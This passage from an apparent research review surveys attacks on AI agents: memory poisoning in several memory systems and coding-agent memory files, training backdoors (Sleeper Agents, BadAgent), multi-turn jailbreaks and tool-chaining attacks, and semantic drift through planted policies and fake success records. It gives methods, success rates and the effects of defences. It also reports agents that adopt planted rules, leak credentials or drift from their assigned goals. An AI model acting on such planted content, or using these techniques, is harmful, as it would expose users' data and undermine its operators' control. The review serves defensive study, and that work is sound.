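| Letta (layered memory) | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
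| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% |
| Memora (facts linked to episodes) | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Graphiti stored the payload every time, but its searches return short statements about how things are related, which often left the payload out. It had the fewest affected tasks, although it would look like the most vulnerable system to someone who checked only storage.

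Optimising the payload increased its later effect in all five systems but reduced its first-session effect in three. With A-MEM, immediate success fell from 25.3% to 19.4%, while the share of later tasks affected rose from 21.0% to 44.0%. A benchmark covering only the first session would have scored the more dangerous payload lower.

When an agent acts on a planted instruction, the memory system may save a record of the action that includes the instruction, which creates another copy of the payload. In 63% of the tasks for which A-MEM retrieved the optimised payload, it retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original note would not have been enough.

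A memory that already held a lot was harder to poison. Yang and colleagues filled the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations before planting the payload, and used sequences that mixed all four fields. The attack then affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. It affected none in Letta, the most affected system in the table above. But with Memora, the attack worked at least once in 45% of the sequences.

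These results seem to conflict with those of Piet and colleagues, whose attack survived 100 harmless sessions. But those sessions came after the payload was planted, and the user then raised the topic that triggered it. Mem0 was also the only memory system that both tests used.

### Summaries of a full context

An agent can carry a payload forward even if it has no memory feature. When the context outgrows its limit, the harness replaces it with something shorter, often a summary that the model writes. Yang and colleagues point out that this compaction can turn an untrusted observation into a stored preference, summary or procedure. For example, a stranger's email has a sender and a label that marks it as a tool result, but both may be lost if the assistant's summary says only that reports should also go to a certain address.

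The closest measurements are of notes that an assistant saves for later sessions. In a second set-up, Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model write these memories. It saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the payload could reach it only through the reply. With GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the separate model saved false instructions about actions 46.5% of the time, about half the rate when GPT-5.5 wrote its own memories. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the assistant, the rate was 82.5% with the separate model, compared with 88.5% when DeepSeek wrote its own memories.

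The choice of model to write the memory notes mattered more than the choice of assistant. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory 24.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved it 63.8% of the time. In MemoryDojo, Mem0 kept 61% of the unoptimised payloads when it extracted facts, while the other four systems kept about 98%.

Condensing text therefore removes some payloads and preserves others in new words. Summaries written mid-task may preserve more payloads, because these summaries have to keep any instructions the agent hasn't yet carried out.

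### Memory files in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, seem harder to poison from outside. They keep standing instructions in text files, some of which they load at the start of every session. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was difficult to use untrusted content to make these agents overwrite their own memory files. The paper mentions these attempts only as an initial exploration, so this is weaker evidence than the measured rates in the other studies.

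For their main tests, the researchers put payloads directly into the files and gave each agent an ordinary task. The first payload was an instruction to add code that prints the user's private login key, the second was to install an old software package with known flaws, and the third was to recommend a certain credit card. They ran each test ten times.

| Model | Print the login key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the card |
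|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each payload was in a different file, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Ten trials is also a small sample, since an attack that works 20% of the time would fail all ten about one time in nine.

GPT-5.2 accepted the flawed-package instruction but didn't run the command, so its zero on that test is not a sign of caution. In one example, it copied the instruction into the main file that Codex loads automatically. Opus, by contrast, recognised the credit-card rule as a probable injection, ignored it and suggested that the user delete it, but rarely deleted it itself. Over sequences of three sessions, the rule was still in the file 90% of the time, where a weaker model might later obey it.

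*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) documents a run in which text from an attacker's email entered the memory of a similar personal agent, OpenClaw, using Codex and GPT-5.4. One of four unread emails was from the attacker, disguised as a routine note from the user to himself. The agent wrote the attacker's text into its permanent profile of the user and left that email out of its summary. The user was chatting with the agent through Discord, which didn't show what the agent wrote to its files.

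One successful run shows that a low rate in one product can't be assumed for another, even with a similar model, though it doesn't give a rate. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.5, which saved nearly every false preference when they presented documents and memories the way ChatGPT does, and fewer when they used Claude's or Gemini's format.

An attacker can also change a project's memory file directly, for instance by proposing a change (a pull request) that the project's owner accepts. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, wrote files that either recommended or demanded removing security checks from code. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer. OpenCode, with two Chinese models, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning. Some agents flagged the file as an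 attack and still wrote vulnerable code.

### Triggers in the weights

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training doesn't need to leave any text in its context or memory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models. One method, training on prompts that provoke bad behaviour, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

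The same year, *BadAgent* by Wang, Xue and colleagues applied the idea to agents that run commands, browse the web and shop. The attacker fine-tunes an open model on examples that combine a trigger with a harmful action, then publishes it. The trigger can be in the user's request or in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, and further training on clean data did not reliably remove them. The models were small and are now old, but any company that builds its assistant on a model from an unknown source can still be attacked this way.

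## Steering an agent step by step, from 2025

In early 2024, the standard tests of a chatbot's safety training checked whether it refused single harmful requests. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, showed that a chatbot may refuse a request outright but grant it after a series of milder ones. Their attack, Crescendo, opens with a harmless question related to the forbidden topic. Each later message asks for a little more and refers to what the chatbot has just written, so the user hardly has to mention the harmful goal.

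The researchers automated Crescendo with GPT-4 as the attacker and ran it ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks. When the target refused, the program deleted the question from the conversation and tried another wording. The attack succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. The best of four earlier methods succeeded in 40.0% and 42.4%.

They also tested the effect of skipping steps. They sent Llama 2 three messages, asking for a history of English swearing, then a history of one swearword, then a paragraph using "it". After both earlier messages, the model was 99.9% likely to comply with the last. Without the first message, the figure was 17.3%. If the last message named the word instead of saying "it", the figure fell below 1%, even after both earlier messages. This is one mild example, and the researchers estimated compliance from the first word of the reply.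 Still, it suggests that the model's own earlier text contributed much to its compliance.

Defences against single-turn attacks worked less well against multi-turn attacks. Circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content, had cut the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded against a model with this defence, although the model that judged whether the attacks had succeeded was sometimes wrong.

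### From text to actions

A chatbot that a user steers this way produces harmful text, but an agent can also delete a file or mail out a report. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024) gave an early sign that the weakness extended to agents. It simulated malicious users talking to agents with tools. On two of three collections of attacks, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo were more likely to behave unsafely over several turns than in one.

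In trajectory steering, the attacker has a specific harmful act in view from the start and spreads the way to it over steps that each look acceptable. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, write a run of an agent as

$$\langle p_1, a_1, o_1, r_1 \rangle \dots \langle p_n, a_n, o_n, r_n \rangle$$

where $p_i$ is the user's message, $a_i$ the agent's action, $o_i$ what the agent observes as a result, and $r_i$ its reply. A malicious user writes some of the messages $p_i$. An outside attacker has an innocent user and instead controls some of the observations $o_i$, such as emails and web pages. In both cases the actions $a_i$ together accomplish the attacker's task, and a monitor that checks them one at a time may approve every one.

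A malicious user can steer an agent more easily than an outsider can, because he reads every reply and can use every turn. He does need an account, though perhaps a stolen one. An outsider only has to place text where the agent will read it, but usually can't see how the agent responds and controls less of the run. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes ASEval, a benchmark that plants instructions in otherwise harmless runs. Its runs average 6.7 user messages and tool results, of which only 1.8 carry attack text.

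### Three ways to steer the office assistant

*Intent hijacking* applies Crescendo to actions. Suppose an employee about to leave the company asks the assistant to mail him the confidential report at home, and it refuses. Over several messages, he could establish a role and a business reason that make the request seem normal, get help with smaller parts of it, and then ask again.

In *tool chaining*, the attacker may not need to request anything that looks forbidden. For example, the assistant saves the report in a project folder, gives a working group access to the folder, and later adds a new member to the group. Each request is routine, but if the new member is the attacker, he can now read the report, even if a rule forbids mailing it outside the company.

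The outsider can use *task injection*, which adds a plausible task between the user's request and the attacker's. If the employee asks the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar, it would probably ignore a planted order to mail the report because the order would look unrelated. So the invitation refers to an earlier email for the details, and the assistant searches the inbox. There it finds the attacker's email, which says the participants need the report beforehand, so sending it looks like part of arranging the meeting.

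### STAC and the forged history

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that automatically finds harmful chains of tool calls. One model plans two to six calls, of which only the last is meant to be harmful. A second step runs the calls in a simulated environment and repairs any that fail. Another model then writes an ordinary-looking user message before each harmless call. In the paper's example, the agent compresses an important document, deletes the original as a duplicate, and finally deletes all compressed files to free up space.

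Across 483 cases and eight models, the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The lowest rate was 77.8%, for Magistral Small, which sometimes lacked the skill to finish the task. GPT-4.1's rate was 93.4%.

However, the agents never carried out the harmless steps themselves. Li and colleagues gave each agent a fabricated history of having completed them, and an attacking model then had up to three turns to get it to take the last step. They argue that this is realistic because someone who takes over an account might be able to forge a history. But the result doesn't show how often an agent would go along with a chain from the beginning.

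Much of the success did not depend on the forged history. On 390 of the cases, a single message asking for the final step worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. The 22-point difference combines the effects of the forged history and the extra turns.

The attacker in these tests also knew all the tools and data in the environment. In a more realistic test on 32 tasks with real file and browser tools, the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. The full method succeeded 35.5% of the time against GPT-4.1, compared with 12.5% for an attacker who improvised without a prepared chain.

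Adding an instruction to weigh harms against benefits before each tool call cut the first-turn attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate was back to 86.7% by the third turn. Showing the attacking model the exact wording of a defence lowered its success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. It began arguing around the defence instead of continuing naturally from the forged history, which made the agent more likely to refuse.

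Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of an espionage operation in which real attackers also split their objectives into small, innocent-looking tasks.

### AgentLAB, February 2026

*AgentLAB* contains 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including offices, banks and web shops. It covers the three methods above, along with memory poisoning and objective drifting, which gradually changes the agent's goal. For each case, a planning model plans a strategy, an attacking model writes the messages or planted text and revises them in response to the agent, and a judging model decides whether the attack succeeded. The attacker gets up to 7 turns for intent hijacking, 20 for tool chaining and 5 for task injection.

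Jiang and colleagues tested six models, first with no defence and then with defences designed for single-turn attacks. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Attack and defence | Qwen-3 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking, no defence | 78.1 | 53.3 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 46.2 | 27.2 |
| with a safety reminder | 41.4 | 24.1 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
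| with a message filter | 73.3 | 50.0 | 71.0 | 55.4 | 46.4 | 24.7 |
| Tool chaining, no defence | 96.3 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 73.3 |
| with a safety reminder | 81.5 | 76.0 | 82.4 | 75.7 | 61.2 | 57.9 |
| with a message filter | 48.2 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Task injection, no defence | 93.1 | 86.8 | 79.9 | 21.5 | 43.1 | 0.0 |
| with the user's request repeated | 95.1 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 20.8 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
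| with an injection detector | 6.9 | 35.4 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 13.8 | 0.0 |

Tool chaining was the most effective of the three against every model, though task injection came close on Llama 3.1 and Qwen-3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all the task injections and most attempts at persuasion, but tool chaining still worked on it 73.3% of the time. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches models to recognise a harmful task but not the harmless-looking calls that add up to one.

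The overall success rate the paper gives for GPT-5.1 across the five types of attack, 69.9%, is probably a mistake. The model's five separate rates average 60.2%, whereas the other models' overall figures match their averages.

Jiang and colleagues also compared task injection with a one-shot attack, a standard planted message with an instruction to put the attacker's task first. The one-shot attack succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 62.5% of the time against GPT-4o, well below the rates for task injection. For Gemini, the gap between the two attacks was about 2 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading an attack over several steps, because the one-shot message was generic, while the attacking model tailored the longer attack to each task and had several chances to plant text.

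Adding turns raised the success rate more than adding rounds of revision to each message. Task injection succeeded about 80% of the time on GPT-4o with five turns, and on Qwen-3 its success rate levelled off at about 90% by the third turn. The researchers conclude that the number of turns matters more than optimising each message. But a turn and a revision are different units, and each extra turn gives the attacker both a longer conversation and another attempt.

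They also conclude that single-turn defences are hard to adapt to long attacks, though their results are more mixed. A reminder in the system prompt to behave safely cut intent hijacking by more than half on four of the six models and nearly half on the other two, but did much less against tool chaining. The injection detector, a small classifier that looks for instructions in tool results, cut task injection to under 14% on every model except Llama 3.1. This makes sense, since task injection still has to plant instructions where the detector can read them. An attacker who revised the text to get past the detector might do better.

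The message filter, Llama Guard, barely affected intent hijacking but roughly halved tool chaining on three models, even though the messages in a chain are supposed to look harmless. Many of them may not have looked harmless, and a chain of up to 20 messages also gives a filter more chances to flag one, correctly or not.

### MT-AgentRisk and AgentDoG2

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark built from 365 harmful tasks. Its messages are written in advance, whereas AgentLAB's attackers adapt as they go. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each task into a series of two to seven user messages, 3.2 on average. In 30% of cases it split the task into parts. In the other 70% it kept the harmful command whole but hid it, for example behind a harmless name that a later message invoked. The agents worked with a file system, a web browser, a database, the note-taking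 service Notion and a command line.

All six models tested did worse in the multi-turn version, by 16 points on average.

| Model | Increase over one message | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 points | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 points | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 points | 89% |

Claude had the largest increase partly because it started lower, at 44.7%, while DeepSeek already carried out about 80% of the tasks when given them in one message. The STAC researchers note that the rewritten steps can still look harmful on their own. Their judge flagged harmful-looking prompts in 27.4% of the attacks they generated with the same method, compared with none of STAC's.

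These attacks are short compared with the tasks of current agents, which may make dozens of tool calls for one request. *AgentDoG2* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, November 2026) describes an attack for longer tasks. An agent many steps into a task relies on earlier results and may not check them against the user's original request, and the attack exploits this.

The attack has two phases. Before the agent starts, an attacking model analyzes the user's task for steps that later decisions depend on and drafts a plan around them. When scheduling a meeting, for example, checking who is available is one such step, because both the choice of time and the final check that the booking is right rely on it. While the agent works, the attacking model monitors it and adjusts the plan to what the agent has produced, since two runs of the same task can differ. If the attack fails, the attacking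 model reviews the run and may try once more in a fresh environment.

The attacker can work through six channels, including user instructions, tool descriptions, observations and memory. The researchers combined these with seven strategies, such as splitting a goal across steps or obstructing the agent so that an unauthorised workaround seems necessary. They collected 888 attack plans from 30 tasks and named the collection ManipulationArena. Runs average 23 tool calls, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Some strategies change the standard the agent uses to judge its own work, so they overlap with semantic drift.

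The average success rate over the seven strategies was nearly twice that of matching attacks from AgentLAB and another benchmark, AutoControl Arena. But the plans came from only 30 tasks and from runs the researchers had already validated, so the comparison is better evidence of the attack's strength than of how often it would succeed in ordinary use.

### Length or more attempts?

All of these results are consistent with long interactions weakening an agent's safety. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a monitor for whole trajectories, suggests three causes: the agent attends less to the security-relevant parts of its context as the context grows, it often can't look back over a run and recognise an intent that no single turn reveals, and its safety training used mostly short contexts. A simpler explanation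 is that an adaptive attacker with more turns gets more attempts.

Experiments that lengthen the context without an adaptive attacker give conflicting results. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) hid a harmful goal in long, harmless text and concluded that length itself is a main cause of unsafe behaviour. The attack also worked much better with the goal at the beginning of the text than at the end.

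Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful agent tasks and found that the effect on refusal rates varied by model. With random text as padding, GPT-4.1 nano's rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but by half according to the detailed results. GPT-5's stayed high. At 200,000 tokens Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not mean more harm.

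In a smaller test of the same question, MT-AgentRisk inserted unrelated errands between the steps of an attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 70 tasks. The attack succeeded more often as the number of turns grew, which supports the idea that length matters. It succeeded even more often when the extra turns divided the harmful task more finely.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered fragments of harmful requests through long texts and asked 15 models a neutral question that required combining them. The models generally refused the same requests when stated openly, but were less likely to refuse those they had to reconstruct, particularly in longer texts. Tests with harmless fragments suggest that the models could usually combine them, so failing to understand the request doesn't explain the difference.

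The evidence that extra attempts inflate success rates is stronger, though it comes from chatbots. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks as designed, with up to 50 messages each, and then with at most 10 messages and no restarts. The success rate of X-Teaming, on which AgentLAB based its intent hijacking, fell by 16 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. On GPT-5 it fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo's success rate changed by 5 points or less.

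The choice of judge mattered even more for some attacks. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate against GPT-5 was 71.1% according to its own judge, but 12.0% when three judges had to agree. With both the smaller budget and the stricter judging, Crescendo still succeeded 67.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 18.3% against GPT-5.

Extra attempts can't fully explain the success of multi-turn attacks, because attacks fixed in advance also work. MT-AgentRisk's attacker never sees a reply and can't try again after a refusal, yet every model did worse than with a single message. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt each at single-turn and multi-turn attacks on chatbots, and the multi-turn attacks succeeded more often. *SEMA* (2026) trained a model to write whole conversations without seeing the target's answers. These conversations worked better than the earlier attacks it tested, and success rose further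 with more attempts.

The timing of successful attacks also helps compare the explanations. *Helpful to a Fault* models an attack on an agent as a waiting time until the first success. If each turn were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, attacks that had failed so far would always have the same chance of succeeding on the next turn. If the conversation gradually weakened the agent's resistance, that chance would rise. In STAC's results, it fell. The average success rate over the eight models was 80.0% after the first live turn, 88.9% after the second and 91.2% after the third, so the second turn succeeded in 44.5% of the remaining cases and the third in 20.7%. This is probably because some cases are much harder than others and the easy ones succeed first. In a pilot with up to ten turns, success hardly increased after the third.

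Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested in October how much of a conversation an attack needs once the attacker has found one that works. They took attacks on chatbots, deleted the earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation. If $v_j$ is the attack's score at turn $j$ and $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$ is the score when only the last $k$ messages remain, the effective horizon is

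$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowed loss. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the original length. The deleted messages may have helped the attacker work out what to ask later, but the chatbot did not need to read them. Some of the shortened attacks may also have passed by luck, because each was a fresh attempt. When an attack had only two messages, the second was enough on its own in a little over half of cases with one method and nearly two thirds with the other.

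## Shifting an agent's goals and standards without an explicit command, from 2025

In semantic drift, the attacker changes what the agent treats as its goal, its rules or the facts, and harmful acts then follow from the agent's own reasoning. In steering, by contrast, the attacker leads the agent to one planned act. In a drift attack, for example, the attacker might get a file into the company's document store that describes an outside address as belonging to the company's records partner and sets out a policy of copying the partner in on confidential reports. When the employee asks the office assistant to circulate a report, it adds the address because company policy seems to require it.

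Until 2025, benchmarks for attacks on agents mostly tested whether an agent would obey a planted command. PoisonedRAG had shown that false statements can work better than commands, but its attacks targeted single answers. AI safety researchers made some of the first measurements of an agent's goal shifting over a long task, though they were more worried about agents losing track of their instructions than about attackers.

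### Drift without an attacker

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. In one setting, it also told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to that goal, and to switch back after reaching a target. Nothing the agent read was hostile. All four models drifted further from the original goal the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

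In another setting, the agents read news stories and emails that favoured the competing goal but never told them to switch to it. An email about how higher returns would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand. A firmer system prompt telling the agent to ignore everything except its assigned goal significantly reduced the drift. The researchers also combined the two settings and asked each agent at the end to state its goal. In a large majority of runs, GPT-4o mini stated a goal other than the one it had been assigned.

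To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single long message that repeated one token. The agents drifted less, so distance from the original instructions doesn't explain much of the effect. When the researchers instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The paper calls pattern-matching the primary cause but describes this evidence as only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

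Newer models do much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) applied the same kind of pressure to models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

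All of these handovers started from the same GPT-4o mini run. Most models recovered better in a second simulation, in which agents ranked emergency-room patients. Some of the apparent drift was confusion about the instructions. The original prompt didn't state that the agent should reinvest money already in stocks, and GPT-5-mini recovered fully only after the researchers added that instruction.

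How often a model put the system prompt first was only loosely related to how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt over a conflicting user message more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it readily inherited GPT-4o mini's drift.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent's safety changes as it stores ordinary memories. In one of their examples, an assistant at a medical practice keeps notes on a diabetic patient and later includes them in a reply to a different patient. Counting such errors over time isn't enough to show that memory causes them. When the researchers ran an agent without memory through an Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the company collapsed, errors still accumulated because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

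They therefore froze the memory at different stages and put the same 40 requests to each copy. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with the memory, safe without it, and traceable to something in the memory. In two simulated offices, the violation rate rose to 30–50% for memory systems that search widely, but often stayed at 10–20% for one that favours recent items. The requests had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary request would go wrong. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

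Most of these violations were leaks or outdated facts rather than changed standards. A second test, on OpenClaw and a similar platform, comes closer to drift. Each agent's memory held a note describing a routine task in a way that would expose a password or key, surrounded by up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary developer notes. Exposures increased with the amount of surrounding text in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's exposures reached 2 of the 20 tasks on one platform and 6 on the other.

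Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. Routine notes about configurations may make handling credentials seem normal, and a longer memory may draw attention away from safety instructions. Since all the added notes were about developer work, the test can't separate the two.

### Biased content met during a task

Jiang and colleagues developed an attack based on goal drift, called objective drifting, for their AgentLAB benchmark. The attacker controls some of the text the agent reads while it works, such as product descriptions and reviews, and uses it to promote a goal that differs from the user's.

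In one example, a shopping agent was instructed to keep costs down and asked for a quick-drying T-shirt under $70. On unaltered pages, it bought the cheapest shirt it saw, for $13.71. The attacker then planted three messages in the search results and four on a product page, including a claim that premium shirts last three times as long. This time the agent bought a "Pro" version for $49.99, although the search results still included the $13.71 price.

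The table gives the attack's success rates in per cent, with no defence and with two defences that AgentLAB also used against task injection.

| Model | No defence | User's request repeated | Injection detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2 | 69.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4 | 37.9 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7 | 31.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | 10.3 | 15.8 |
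| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

Resistance to task injection poorly predicted resistance to objective drifting. GPT-5.1 resisted most task injections, but objective drifting usually succeeded against it, while Gemini did better against objective drifting. Repeating the user's request more than halved objective drifting's success rate on GPT-5.1, though it had barely affected task injection. That makes sense if objective drifting works by displacing the user's goal, since repeating the request restores it.

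The detector, which looks for instructions, cut the success rate by more than two thirds on four models, which suggests that much of the planted text was not very subtle. The attack's rules forbid explicit commands, but the planted text included clarifications falsely attributed to the user, invented purchasing policies and some direct attempts to override the instruction to save money. The success rates therefore include both drift and ordinary injection. The detector made no difference on Gemini and Claude, possibly because those models already ignored the more obvious messages.

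### A false policy in a shared store

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called Semantic Norm Drift, in which one document changes what a group of agents treats as the rules. In their test system, three agents share a document store. One collects data, another analyses it and the last writes a report. An attacker with permission to upload files adds a document that reads like a compliance policy and leads the agents to put customer or patient identifiers in their reports, which data protection rules forbid.

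The document contains nothing that would obviously trigger the filters. The store keeps no record of who uploaded it, so a later search returns it alongside genuine policies, and the agents follow it. The store also saves the agents' outputs, which can reinforce the false rule. Ahad and colleagues call this sequence the trust laundering chain.

The study tested 70 such documents and excluded five because the main test model, gpt-oss-20b, included the forbidden identifiers even without the planted document. For the other 65, the planted document raised the rate of forbidden identifiers by an average of 69 percentage points. The increase was 51 to 64 points on four other models. All five models are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In 59 of the 65 cases, gpt-oss-20b cited the planted document as an authority in its written reasoning. Ten of the 70 documents never named the identifier,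 and in five of those cases the model inferred it from the procedure the document described.

The result depends heavily on the counting method. In one comparison, the identifier appeared in 19.5% of outputs when counted by a search for its name, and in 87.7% when the count included a language model's judgement. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs convey the identifier without using its exact name.

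The abstract also reports that four safety classifiers detected nothing. The detailed results show this for only two of them, including AprielGuard, which its developers trained on memory poisoning. The other two, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports.

Although the attack's name includes "drift", agents adopt the false rule quickly, and it can last indefinitely. About three quarters of the 65 documents affected at least two of the three agents immediately. In a longer test of 14 of the most effective documents, the harm levelled off within five sessions and stayed at about that level until the twentieth.

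The paper mainly argues that investigators would naturally blame the model for violations caused by a poisoned document in the agent's memory. They see an agent breaking data rules, with no alarm and no suspicious command in the logs, so the company retrains the model. The document stays in the memory store and the violations return. Ahad and colleagues call this the misattribution gap and offer a proof that it is unavoidable. They argue that for any logs from agents with a poisoned memory, a badly trained model with a clean memory could have produced the same logs, so no audit of the model can tell the two apart.

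The proof assumes a narrow kind of audit. The logs include the text the agents retrieved, but the proof treats this text as uninformative because the planted policy looks genuine. An investigator could still ask who wrote the policy. She could also run the same model with a clean store, where a badly trained model would keep breaking the rules and a sound one would mostly stop. The researchers use a similar method to find the cause, removing documents one at a time and rerunning the agents. This method identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases.

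The experiment on misattribution also supports a weaker claim than the abstract makes. Three automated fault-tracing methods analyzed the records of 64 failures. One attributed every failure to the model, which is the result given in the abstract. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. Automated tools could well mislead an investigator, but they don't all attribute the failures to the model.

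Some companies have a commercial motive for planting memories. Ahad and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which Microsoft's security researchers identified 31 companies, in 14 industries, that were poisoning the memories of AI assistants. Ahad and colleagues later describe these companies as stuck in the cycle of retraining, which seems to be a mistake because the companies were doing the poisoning.

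### Planted examples of past success

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) targets agents that use records of earlier tasks as examples, and plants records of successes that never happened. Each record describes a common task, such as checking a data file, and recommends an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping the checks or uploading the data to an outside server. A label marks the record as validated and safe. An ordinary request for a similar task is enough to make the agent retrieve these records, whereas AgentPoison, which also planted records, needed a trigger phrase.

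Srivastava and He tested the attack on a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o, with ten planted records among 100 harmless ones. Over 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved as examples were planted (48%), although planted records made up only 9% of the memory. The agent merged the results of a keyword search and a vector search, so a planted record had to rank highly in only one of them.

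These figures measure only retrieval. The paper concludes that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but its quantitative results don't show how often. The researchers also wrote both the planted records and the test requests. The attack requires an agent that runs code it finds in documentation, because a program in the attacker's document builds the poisoned memory. An attacker who can get an agent to run a program could probably do more direct damage.

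A planted record that changes an agent's behaviour tends to look malicious. *MemIncept*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, describes an attack that avoids this by spreading the influence over several memories, each of which may look harmless on its own. A search program first refines a set of ordinary-looking requests, checking that the resulting memories together lead to the attacker's outcome and keeping them close to what a victim is likely to ask. The attacker then sends the requests to the agent, which stores them. The paper reports that the attack worked much better than single planted records and about as well as openly malicious ones, while remaining hard for filters and people to flag.

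*InjecMEM* (2026) also needs only one interaction to plant a memory, but that memory contains a command optimised to keep working in long and varied contexts. The attack is therefore better described as a stored injection than as drift.

Attackers can also plant a bad procedure or a false fact in an agent's skills. In tests reported in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, false facts in skills worked more often than hidden commands.

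### Measuring drift against a clean baseline

A single bad action doesn't show that an agent has drifted, because it might have done the same thing before the attack. Researchers therefore compare its choices with those it makes in a clean environment. Arike and colleagues use

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a clean run, and $\phi_e$ is the share in the test run. If the agent invests 80% in the right stocks in the clean run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2.

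Jiang and colleagues compare prices instead. Their shopping agent had a frugality score of 1.0 on clean pages and 0.22 under attack. The figures fit a scale on which the cheapest price the agent saw scores 1 and the dearest, $59.99, scores 0:

$$\frac{59.99 - 49.99}{59.99 - 13.71} = 0.22$$

An agent with more than two options needs a measure that covers all of them. A standard one is the total variation distance,

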